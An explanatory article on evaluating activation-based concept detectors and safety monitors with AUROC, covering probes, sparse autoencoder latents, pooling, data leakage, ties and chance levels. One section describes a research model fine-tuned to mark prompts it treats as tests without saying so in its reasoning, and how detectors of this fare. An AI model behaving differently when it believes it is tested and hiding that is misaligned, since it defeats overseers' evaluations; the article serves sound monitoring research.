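# Using AUROC to evaluate concept detectors on held-out data, and its pitfalls when classes are imbalanced or absent

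## What is a concept detector, and what does testing it on held-out data involve?

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called activations. A concept detector is a function that takes activations and returns one score for how strongly a concept is present in the input. The concept can be almost anything a person can label, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, a false statement, or a request for help with a crime. Researchers build detectors to find out what information the activations contain and to monitor models for harmful requests and answers.

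To test a detector, researchers collect labeled inputs and check whether those that contain the concept score higher than those that do not. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random input with the concept scores above a random input without it, with ties counted as one half. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores unrelated to the concept give about 0.5. How useful an AUROC is depends a good deal on how the detector got its score and which inputs were in the test.

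### Three common detectors

Here h denotes the activations at one token in one layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the common choice for h, which is the token's input vector plus the outputs of all the model's processing blocks up to and including that layer. The three common detectors all compute the dot product w · h by multiplying h by a second vector w, entry by entry, and adding up the products. They differ in how they obtain w.

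Difference-in-means needs only two averages. Take a set of positives (inputs labelled as containing the concept) and a set of negatives (inputs labelled as not containing it), and compute

w = (mean of h over the positives) − (mean of h over the negatives), score = w · h.

A linear probe starts from the same labelled examples but finds w by training. It converts w · h, often with a constant added, into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)). An optimizer then adjusts w to bring p close to 1 on positives and close to 0 on negatives, by minimizing the average of −log p over positives and −log(1 − p) over negatives. Because p rises whenever w · h rises, ranking the inputs by either gives the same order.

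Why bother with training, if two averages give a direction for free? The averages ignore how widely activations spread within each class. Suppose h had only two entries, the class means differed by 2 in both, and the variance within each class was 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second. Difference-in-means gives w = (2, 2), and along that direction the class means lie 1.8 standard deviations apart. Dividing each entry by its variance gives w = (0.5, 2), which puts less weight on the noisy entry, and now the means lie 2.2 standard deviations apart. Sadeghi and Becker write the whole range between these two solutions as

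w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ the covariance within the classes, I the identity matrix and λ a number the researcher picks. A very large λ gives back difference-in-means. As λ shrinks, the correction for spread grows. If both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, the fully corrected direction is the best possible one, and a logistic probe with unlimited data would find it too. Real probes have far fewer examples than dimensions, so they only loosely resemble this ideal.

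A sparse autoencoder latent comes from a different procedure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of units of which only a few are active at a time. The one Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units, or latents. Each latent computes

score = σ(w · h + b),

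where b is a learned constant and σ is a function that sets low values to zero, so a latent is zero on most inputs.

An autoencoder's latents are learned without concept labels, so they have to be matched to concepts afterwards. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark with 500 concepts. Choosing latents by their automatically written descriptions gave an average AUROC of 0.695. Choosing the latent with the highest AUROC on labelled training examples raised the average on the test examples to 0.917. Picking the best of many thousands of latents this way is a form of fitting, so the second detector is not label-free, even though its dictionary is. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) goes further by training probes on a small selection of latents.

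### From tokens to passages

These formulas score one token, but labels usually apply to a whole passage, so the detector has to combine its token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the standard options, which include the mean over all tokens, the maximum, and the score at the last token alone. For a five-token passage with scores 0.1, 0.2, 4.0, 0.3 and 0.4, the mean is 1.0, the maximum is 4.0 and the last-token score is 0.4. If the concept appears only in the third token, the maximum reflects it clearly but the last-token score barely does. Intermediate rules include the maximum of a rolling mean and a weighted average whose weights the detector learns.

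The choice of pooling method can matter more than the choice of detector. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the activations of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Maximum pooling averaged an AUROC of 0.925, mean pooling 0.913 and the last token 0.720. The last token did worst in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Their detectors pool vectors just before computing the final score, rather than pooling finished token scores. Sadeghi and Becker, however, found that the last token separated the labels better than maximum pooling in all three of their models, both on true and false answers and on restaurant and shop reviews.

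The texts probably explain much of this. By the last token of a finished review, the model has processed everything relevant. In the middle of a long chain of thought, a single token is a poor sample. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that single-token readings changed by an average of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, from one token to the next. So no pooling rule is right in general, and an AUROC is hard to reproduce if the pooling rule isn't reported with it. Wu and colleagues give the pooling rule as the maximum in their task description but as the mean in their results.

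### Labels, thresholds and the four counts

Testing a detector also requires deciding what counts as a negative. Wu and colleagues generated positives by having a language model answer instructions while working in the concept. Their ordinary negatives are answers to unrelated instructions. For the test, they added hard negatives, which resemble the positives because they use a word connected with the concept, but in another of its senses. A detector that responds only to the word will correctly reject the ordinary negatives but mistake the hard ones for positives.

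The share of inputs that are positive is the prevalence. To turn scores into decisions, one picks a threshold and flags every input that scores at or above it. Each input then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Here is an invented example with 1,000 passages and a prevalence of 10%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
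| Negatives | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags (80/100 = 0.80). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags (90/900 = 0.10). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive (80/170 ≈ 0.47). Accuracy is the share of all inputs on the correct side of the threshold ((80 + 810)/1,000 = 0.89).

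Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table. Precision and accuracy mix the two rows, so they change with prevalence even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. An operating point is the recall and false-positive rate at one threshold. Raising the threshold never increases either rate.

### Training, validation and test data

A detector's success on the examples used to build it is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. When there are more dimensions than examples, training a linear probe can almost always find a w that separates the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026), a probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data and 0.57 on test data.

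The standard remedy is to divide the labelled inputs into three sets. The researcher uses the training data to fit w, and the validation data to choose the layer, the pooling rule, the threshold and how strongly to penalize large weights. After fixing all of these, the researcher scores the test data once. Vera's split was 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test. The rescaling of the activations also used averages from the training data only, because averages over all the data would have carried a little information from the test items into the detector.

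Held-out data are labelled inputs that researchers did not use to fit the detector or choose its settings. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of one fixed split. They divide the data into, say, five folds, fit the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each fold once.

### New items, new groups, new datasets

Test sets that fit that definition can measure very different things. The easiest test uses new items from the same source. A harder one uses new groups. A group is any set of items that share something besides the concept, such as an author, a conversation, or a category of problem. The hardest common test uses a dataset that other people collected in a different way.

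Fomin tested linear probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The mildest test, five-fold cross-validation, gave an AUROC of 0.996. Official test sets from six of the same sources gave 0.997. For the hardest test, Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and pooled the scores for the omitted datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912.

One reason is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. If every Enron email in the collection is benign, a detector can learn to treat email formatting as a sign of harmlessness, and may then miss an attack hidden in an email. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset from sparse autoencoder latents, and it was right 96.6% of the time. One-sided datasets are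 not the whole explanation, since a gap of 12.5 percentage points between cross-validation and the leave-one-out test remained among five datasets with a real mixture of both labels.

The AUROC of 0.996 is a fair estimate of performance on new prompts from the same 18 sources. The 0.912 is a better guide to performance on prompts from other sources, which a deployed monitor will have to classify. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly reports the two separately for each of its probes.

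Groups of related examples also matter for error bars. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of its AUROCs by resampling the test set 1,000 times, drawing whole medical facts rather than single examples. Examples about the same fact are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

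### Leakage between groups

When members of the same group appear in both the training and held-out data, a detector can score well by responding to the group. This is called leakage, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows how complete it can be. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of a language model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which each copy has a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and must avoid saying it. Four training variants per word gave them 20 separately trained copies, or checkpoints, plus the original model. They took about 100 responses from each, averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, and trained a probe to name the secret word, or "base" for the original model.

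In five-fold cross-validation, the probe had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.9997 to 1.0000, averaged over the six labels, even when the model was answering unrelated questions such as multiplying 15 by 27. Taken at face value, this means that the model still represents its secret word while doing arithmetic.

But the folds were not grouped by checkpoint. Of the 100 or so responses from any one checkpoint, about 80 would have been in the training folds and 20 in the test fold. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in many ways unrelated to the word, and each checkpoint has its own pattern of shifts. A probe could learn 20 such patterns, match each to the right word, and reach the same score without detecting "leaf" as a concept. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the result may reflect both the concept and stable signatures of the checkpoints.

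A grouped split would train on three of the four "leaf" checkpoints and test on the fourth, and likewise for the other words. They ran a similar test, training a probe on one training variant and one type of prompt and testing it on the others, and they read the resulting accuracies as evidence that the word itself leaves a trace. This helps, but it doesn't settle the arithmetic case, because the transfer test didn't include the unrelated questions. The variants of a word also share much of their fine-tuning data, so a held-out checkpoint is not entirely new to the probe. The "base" label has only one checkpoint, so no regrouping could separate the label from that checkpoint's fingerprint.

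### Cross-validation inside the test split

Chrabąszcz and colleagues offer a borderline case. They run a probe at every token of a chain of thought and pass features of the resulting curve, such as its slope and its final value, to a second classifier that predicts whether the answer will be harmful or, in mathematics, wrong. To see how much information the curves hold, they used three-fold cross-validation inside the test split, fitting the second classifier on two thirds of the test examples and scoring the remaining third. (Their general protocol describes all the evaluations this way, but they state elsewhere that the harmfulness classifiers came from training splits, which leaves the mathematics results.)

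No classifier here scores an example it was fitted on, so the score is held-out in the narrow sense, but it requires labelled examples from the dataset being tested. The paper therefore calls the result a "diagnostic upper bound on separability", as distinct from the performance of a working monitor. With cross-validation within the dataset, the curve features added 0.20 to the AUROC on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.06 on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the second classifier was instead fitted on the other mathematics dataset, five of the seven models showed no gain over the plain probe. The other two, whose plain probes had done worst on GSM8K, gained a lot on that dataset.

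The "upper bound" is roughly a limit on the score to expect from a classifier of this kind when its training examples come from a different source. The name is a little too strong, because two thirds of a test split is a small training set, and more examples from the same source as the test split might well raise the score.

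## What does AUROC measure?

A detector's recall and false-positive rate depend on its threshold, and researchers who compare detectors often have no particular threshold in mind. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against false-positive rate at every threshold, so researchers don't have to choose one. AUROC is the area under that curve.

Suppose a detector scores ten held-out inputs. The four positives get 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.3, and the six negatives get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

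### Drawing the curve

Start with a threshold above every score. The detector flags nothing, so both rates are 0. Now lower the threshold through the list, one score at a time, and recompute the rates at each stop:

| Threshold | Newly flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | a positive | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | a positive | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | a negative | 0.50 | 1/6 |
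| 0.55 | a positive | 0.75 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | a negative | 0.75 | 2/6 |
| 0.4 | a negative | 0.75 | 3/6 |
| 0.3 | one of each | 1 | 4/6 |
| 0.2 | a negative | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0.1 | a negative | 1 | 1 |

The curve has the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each positive moves it up by 1/4 and each negative moves it right by 1/6. A positive and a negative both score 0.3, so the curve slopes up and to the right there. A perfect detector's curve would reach the top before moving right. Thresholds between two neighbouring scores add no new points, so *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) builds the curve from only the distinct score values and joins the points with straight lines.

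We can find the area by cutting the region under the curve into six vertical strips, each 1/6 wide. From left to right, their heights are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1. The fourth strip's top slopes from 0.75 to 1, so 0.875 is its average height. The heights add up to 4.875, so the area is 4.875/6 = 0.8125.

### Counting pairs

The same number can be calculated without the curve. Pairing every positive with every negative gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Each pair gets 1 point if the positive has the higher score, half a point if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all six negatives, for 6 points each. The positive at 0.55 scores above five, for 5 points. The one at 0.3 scores above two and ties with one, for 2.5 points. The total is 6 + 6 + 5 + 2.5 = 19.5 points out of 24, or 0.8125.

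The two methods agree because each pair corresponds to one of 24 equal cells in the square of the plot, with one row per positive and one column per negative. The rows run from the bottom up and the columns from left to right, both starting with the highest score. A pair's cell lies under the curve exactly when the positive has the higher score, because the curve then climbs past that positive before it moves right past that negative. The curve cuts the tied pair's cell from corner to corner, so half of the cell lies under the curve. If three positives and five negatives shared a score, the curve would cross a block of 15 cells along its diagonal, and half the block would count.

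Statisticians already had a name for this count of points. It is the Mann–Whitney statistic, usually written U, and it belongs to a test of whether one group's values tend to be larger than another's (the Wilcoxon rank-sum test is equivalent). So

AUROC = U / (number of positives × number of negatives).

We can compute U by sorting the scores once instead of comparing every pair, which helps because a test set with 50,000 inputs of each class has 2.5 billion pairs. We rank all the scores from lowest to highest, give tied scores their average rank, add up the ranks of the n positives, and subtract n(n + 1)/2. In the example, the positives have ranks 10, 9, 7 and 3.5, which sum to 29.5, so U = 29.5 − 10 = 19.5.

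### Where the measure came from

ROC curves come from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer, such as a radar operator or a listener in a laboratory, can tell a signal from noise. The pairwise interpretation of AUROC comes from the same field. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, the observer gets two stimuli, one with only noise and one with noise plus a signal, and must pick the one with the signal. The psychologists Green and Swets showed that the area under the ROC curve equals the probability of picking correctly, and Bamber later connected the area to the Mann–Whitney statistic.

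Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought these results together for radiologists, who already plotted ROC curves but mostly judged them by eye. They stressed that the area is the probability of a correct ranking no matter how the scores are distributed. Machine learning researchers adopted the measure later. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compared six learning algorithms on six medical datasets and recommended the area over accuracy as a single-number measure. Probing researchers have also adopted it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* uses AUROC to score its probes on 113 datasets because it does not depend on a threshold.

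In the forced-choice experiment, the observer knows that exactly one of two stimuli contains the signal and only has to compare them. A deployed monitor gets one input at a time and has to compare that input's score with a fixed threshold, which is harder. An AUROC of 0.81 therefore does not mean that the detector classifies 81% of inputs correctly.

### The false-positive rate at a typical positive

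The 24 cells can also be added up row by row. Each row belongs to one positive, and the part of the row that lies outside the area is the share of negatives that score higher than that positive. That share is the false-positive rate with the threshold set at the positive's score. Averaging over the rows gives

AUROC = 1 − (average false-positive rate at the positives' scores).

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for continuous scores, which have no ties. With ties, a negative exactly at the threshold must count as half a false positive. In the example, the false-positive rates at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55 are 0, 0 and 1/6. At 0.3, three negatives score higher and one is tied, so the rate is 3.5/6. The average of the four rates is 0.1875, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.1875 = 0.8125.

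This version is perhaps the most useful for thinking about a monitor. If we lower the threshold just far enough to catch a randomly chosen positive, the detector also flags 18.75% of the negatives on average. The share ranges from zero for the two highest-scoring positives to more than half for the lowest-scoring one.

Every positive has the same weight in the average, so it makes no difference where in the ranking an error sits. McDermott and colleagues prove this as well. Call it a mistake when a negative scores just above a positive, with no other input between them. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount whether they are at the top of the list or at the bottom. In a test set the size of the example, with no ties, that amount is 1/24, or about 0.04. If human reviewers will only ever look at the highest-scoring 1% of inputs, most of these improvements are worth nothing to them.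 (A matching formula for AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight to mistakes near the top.)

### Changes that leave AUROC alone

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them does not change it. In the example, the count is still 19.5 out of 24 if the ten scores are squared, replaced by their logarithms, or multiplied by 50 and reduced by 7. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* lists this property as one reason for AUROC's popularity.

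AUROC is convenient for comparing concept detectors because their scores don't have to be on the same scale. Difference-in-means produces dot products on an arbitrary scale, while a logistic probe produces probabilities, and AUROC can compare them without any conversion. The constant that a probe adds to w · h doesn't affect the result either. However, AUROC doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the concept is present. It would also stay the same if every new input scored 2 points higher than before, though this drift could ruin a monitor with a fixed threshold.

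The change has to be *strictly* increasing and the same for every input. Rounding is not strictly increasing, because it can make different scores equal. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, a probe's probabilities for w · h = 12 and w · h = 20 both round to exactly 1, so it's safer to compute AUROC from w · h than from the probability. Dividing each passage's score by its length can reorder the list, because the divisor varies.

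AUROC is also unaffected by prevalence. If we replace each of the six negatives with ten copies of itself, prevalence drops from 40% to about 6%. The 60 negatives now form 240 pairs with the positives, and the detector gets 195 of them right, so AUROC is still 0.8125. Precision at a threshold of 0.55, however, falls from 0.75 to 0.23, because the detector used to flag three positives and one negative and now flags the same three positives and ten negatives.

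This makes AUROC well suited to experiments that deliberately vary the class balance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* trained probes with the share of positives set at 19 values from 5% to 95%, and gave each test set the same share as its training set. Apart from sampling error, which grows when one class is small, any change in AUROC across these settings has to come from the probe, whereas accuracy and precision can also change because the test set's balance does.

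AUROC is unaffected by prevalence only when the mix of passages within each class stays the same, as it does with exact copies. Real data with more negatives usually contain different negatives. Suppose a researcher adds ten new passages on unrelated subjects instead of copying the six, and all ten score 0. Every positive scores higher than all ten, so the detector now gets 59.5 points out of 64, and AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.93 even though the detector hasn't changed.

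### Two bell curves

If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions, AUROC has a simple formula. Let the positives have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the negatives μ₀ and σ₀. Draw one score from each class and subtract the negative's from the positive's. The difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀². AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is

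AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the two classes have the same standard deviation, and d is the distance between their means measured in standard deviations, this becomes

AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives this short proof, then inverts the formula to d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) to simulate data with a chosen AUROC. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* shows that the formula still holds when the spreads differ, if d is measured in units of the square root of the average of the two variances.

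In the two-entry example from the discussion of difference-in-means, the class means were 1.8 standard deviations apart along the difference-in-means direction and 2.2 apart after the correction for spread. If the scores are normally distributed, those distances give AUROCs of about 0.90 and 0.94.

With equal spreads, d also fixes the whole curve. Its equation, from *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, is

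recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + d).

Setting the false-positive rate to 1% shows how demanding a strict threshold is:

| d | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

Small differences in AUROC near the top of the scale can matter a great deal. Between d = 3 and d = 4, AUROC rises by less than 0.02, while the share of missed positives falls from 25% to 5%. AUROC also shouldn't be read as accuracy on single inputs. The detector with d = 2 ranks 92% of pairs correctly, but on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, even the best threshold classifies only 84% of inputs correctly.

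When the positive and negative scores have unequal spreads, the ROC curve is lopsided, as the tutorial *Ready to ROC?* illustrates, and AUROC alone is a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. For example, two other detectors have the same AUROC of 0.92 as the detector with d = 2. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 66% for the one whose positives are twice as spread out as its negatives, and 7% for the one whose negatives are twice as spread out as its positives. A few very high-scoring negatives are enough to ruin performance at a strict threshold, but they barely affect the number of correctly ranked pairs.

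Hanley and McNeil thought that bell curves fitted data from perception experiments and medical imaging reasonably well, but warned that they may not fit scores computed by regression equations. The same caution applies to probes. Bell curves clearly don't fit the scores of sparse autoencoder latents, because most of those scores are exactly zero.

### Ties and sparse latents

If a latent fires (gives a score above zero) on 40% of positives and on no negatives, the positive scores higher in 40% of the positive-negative pairs. In the other 60%, both scores are zero, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. This looks mediocre because the latent misses most positives, even though every input it flags is a positive.

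The half point for ties is a convention that some definitions omit. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, define AUROC as the probability that a random positive scores strictly higher than a random negative. The two definitions nearly always agree when scores have many decimal places. For the latent above, the strict definition gives 0.4, which wrongly suggests a detector worse than chance. A latent that never fires would get 0 under the strict definition and 0.5 under the usual one. The usual definition is better in this case because a detector that gives every input the same score can do no better than guess. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes the same convention as ties being "resolved at random".

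Coarse scores can produce ties even when they aren't sparse. Hanley and McNeil analyzed one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". About a tenth of the pairs were tied. Counting each tie as half a point gives an area of 0.893, while counting ties as zero would give 0.841. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings, assuming the reader's underlying suspicion followed a bell curve within each class, had an area of 0.911. The straight lines joining the points on the ROC curve run below the smooth curve, so coarse scores tend to understate how well a finer scale would have separated the classes.

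The coarsest possible detector only answers yes or no. It wins a pair outright when it flags the positive and not the negative, and it earns half a point when it treats both alike. Adding these up gives

AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2.

The detector from the table of 1,000 passages, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, would therefore have an AUROC of 0.85 if only its yes-or-no answers were available. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) derives the formula and compares it with the output of statistical software. On an invented dataset of 169 cases, several R packages, Python's scikit-learn, SAS and one Stata command all returned 0.604. A second Stata command, which gave no credit for ties, returned 0.364.

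Real latents are somewhere between a yes-or-no answer and a continuous score, because their values vary when they fire. In practice, AUROC often depends mostly on how frequently the latent fires in each class, and this variation adds little. Suppose a latent fires on 40% of positives and 10% of negatives. It fires on both examples in only 4% of positive-negative pairs, and the size of the activation matters only in those pairs. If the latent ranked all of them correctly, its AUROC would be 0.67, and if it ranked them all wrongly, 0.63.

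This also limits the AUROC of a latent that fires on a share r of positives to at most (1 + r)/2, however strongly it fires. To reach an AUROC of 0.9, for example, a latent must fire on at least 80% of positives. This is easier when each example is a whole passage, because with maximum pooling the latent only has to be active on one token.

Muschelli mainly objects to the straight line that tied inputs add to the plot. The curve for the latent with an AUROC of 0.7 goes straight up to a recall of 0.4 and then slopes in one long line to the top right corner. No threshold gives the recall of 0.7 at a false-positive rate of 0.5 that a reader could infer from this line. Reaching that point requires flagging half of the silent inputs at random, which is useless in a monitor. He recommends reporting how the curve treats ties, and considers drawing it as steps, which would make the missing operating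 points visible. Steps show the detector's performance more accurately, but the area under them is the strict version of AUROC, with the faults described above. It is probably better to show a stepped plot alongside an area that counts ties as one half.

Comparisons between yes-or-no detectors and graded ones need care for the same reason. If the detector with the ten scores reported only whether each score was at least 0.55, its recall would be 0.75 and its false-positive rate 1/6. Its AUROC would drop from 0.81 to 0.79, or to 0.75 with a threshold of 0.8. An evaluation script that passes yes-or-no predictions instead of scores to an AUROC function makes this mistake without any warning. Muschelli suggests that it may be fairer to set the graded detector to its best threshold and compare recall and false-positive rates directly.

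## What do scores of 0.5 and below mean?

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, the average result for a detector whose scores are unrelated to the labels. On a small test set, such a detector's AUROC can be far from 0.5. A detector whose scores separate the two classes perfectly can also have an AUROC of 0.5, if the positives lie at both ends of the score range and the negatives lie between them.

### Why chance is 0.5

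A detector that gives every input a random score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average. In any pair of one positive and one negative, each is equally likely to have the higher score, and a tie earns half a point, so the pair is worth half a point on average. AUROC is the average over all such pairs. The result is the same at any prevalence, including with 5 positives and 995 negatives, which make 4,975 pairs. Accuracy does depend on prevalence, and with those inputs a detector that never flags anything is right 99.5% of the time.

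A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. An AUROC of exactly 0.500 on a real test set is therefore a reason to check the raw scores. The cause may be a latent that never fires, or probabilities that have all rounded to 1.

### How far chance can stray

When the scores are unrelated to the labels and contain no ties, the standard error of AUROC with m positives and n negatives is

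√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

The formula comes from the Mann–Whitney statistic U. *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives the variance of U as mn(m + n + 1)/12. AUROC is U divided by mn, so its variance is the variance of U divided by (mn)². On large test sets, a useless detector's AUROC roughly follows a normal distribution centered on 0.5 (*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, 2018), so about 95% of useless detectors score within two standard errors of 0.5.

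| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Range for 95% of useless detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.195 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 36 | 36 | 0.069 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 5 | 995 | 0.129 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

For 36 positives and 36 negatives, the standard error is √(73/15,552) ≈ 0.07. For 5 positives and 995 negatives, it is √(1,001/59,700) ≈ 0.13, almost twice as large even though the test set has about 14 times as many inputs. Adding more negatives would hardly help. With unlimited negatives, the share that each positive outscores would be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12. AUROC would be the average of five such numbers, so its standard error would be √(1/60), still about 0.13.

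This formula applies only to detectors with no signal. When the true AUROC is not 0.5, the variance depends on the data, as *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) points out. So a researcher can use the formula to check whether 0.60 is distinguishable from chance, but not to calculate the error bar for a detector that scores 0.90.

### Shuffling the labels

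Label shuffling can test whether an AUROC could be due to chance without assuming a bell curve or an absence of ties. The test keeps the scores fixed, randomly reassigns the labels while keeping the number of positives the same, and recomputes AUROC, repeating this a thousand or so times. The share of shuffles with an AUROC at least as high as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that high.

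There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten inputs in the earlier example are the positives. Thirteen of them (6.2%) give an AUROC of at least 0.8125, so an AUROC of 0.81 from ten inputs is fairly weak evidence that the detector works at all.

The shuffle has to preserve any grouping of labels in the data. If a test set contains ten passages about each fact and all ten share a label, those ten labels should be shuffled as a block, for the same reason that error bars should be computed over facts rather than passages.

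Shuffling labels within groups shows how much of the score comes from something other than the concept. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts from each of two sources, and 80 are malicious in the first source and 20 in the second. A detector that only recognizes the first source has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, for an AUROC of 0.8. If we shuffle labels across the whole test set, the shuffled scores cluster around 0.5, which makes 0.8 look like strong evidence that the detector has found the concept. But if we shuffle labels only within each source, the counts of 80 and 20 stay the same and every shuffle gives exactly 0.8, so the source accounts for the whole score. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* develops permutation methods to estimate how well a classifier would do without this kind of confounder.

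### Scores below 0.5

Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the ranking, which turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A detector with an AUROC of 0.1 therefore separates the classes as well as one with an AUROC of 0.9, but it usually scores negatives higher than positives.

The standard error helps determine whether a low score could be due to chance. With 36 inputs in each class, for example, 0.43 is only one standard error below 0.5, which is consistent with chance. If the score is too low for chance to explain, the cause may be a simple mistake, such as reversed labels. Some methods also produce an axis whose sign is arbitrary. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the axis along which a set of activations varies most, but it doesn't determine which end corresponds to the concept.

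More worryingly, a direction's relationship to its concept can reverse from one setting to another. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found this repeatedly in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treats a prompt as a test, and not to mention being tested in its reasoning. They used the sign as the label and tested whether detectors built on the original model could predict it from activations that the fine-tuned model computes before writing the sign.

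The detector TH-16 is a difference-in-means direction built from 16 prompts that announce an evaluation and 16 that announce real use. Just before the model started reasoning, TH-16 had an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 0.477 on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The WildChat score has a 95% interval of 0.442 to 0.512, which includes 0.5, so TH-16 is better described as useless there than as reversed. The BBH score is less impressive than it looks, because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the reasoning, where TH-16 used a different layer, its BBH score dropped to 0.427, which is a real reversal because the whole interval, 0.401 to 0.453, is below 0.5.

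An even larger reversal involves an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. At the first token of the BBH prompts, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.967 without an added system prompt and 0.103 when a system prompt told the model that it belonged to a fictional model family. At that token, the prompts differ only in their first word. The oracle's scores separated the two opening words well in both conditions, but in opposite orders. A researcher who used one condition to choose the sign of the scores would have gotten badly wrong results in the other.

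### Picking the best of many

Reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC avoids the problem of signs, but it raises the chance level above 0.5, because the reported number can never fall below 0.5. A useless detector's AUROC roughly follows a bell curve centred on 0.5, and values on a bell curve lie on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the centre. With 36 positives and 36 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.069, so the new chance level is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.069 ≈ 0.55.

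Choosing the best of several layers or latents has a larger effect. The table shows the average result for detectors whose scores are random and independent of one another:

| What the researcher reports | 36 positives, 36 negatives | 5 positives, 995 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, sign fixed in advance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The best of 10 detectors | 0.61 | 0.70 |
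| The best of 80 detectors | 0.67 | 0.81 |

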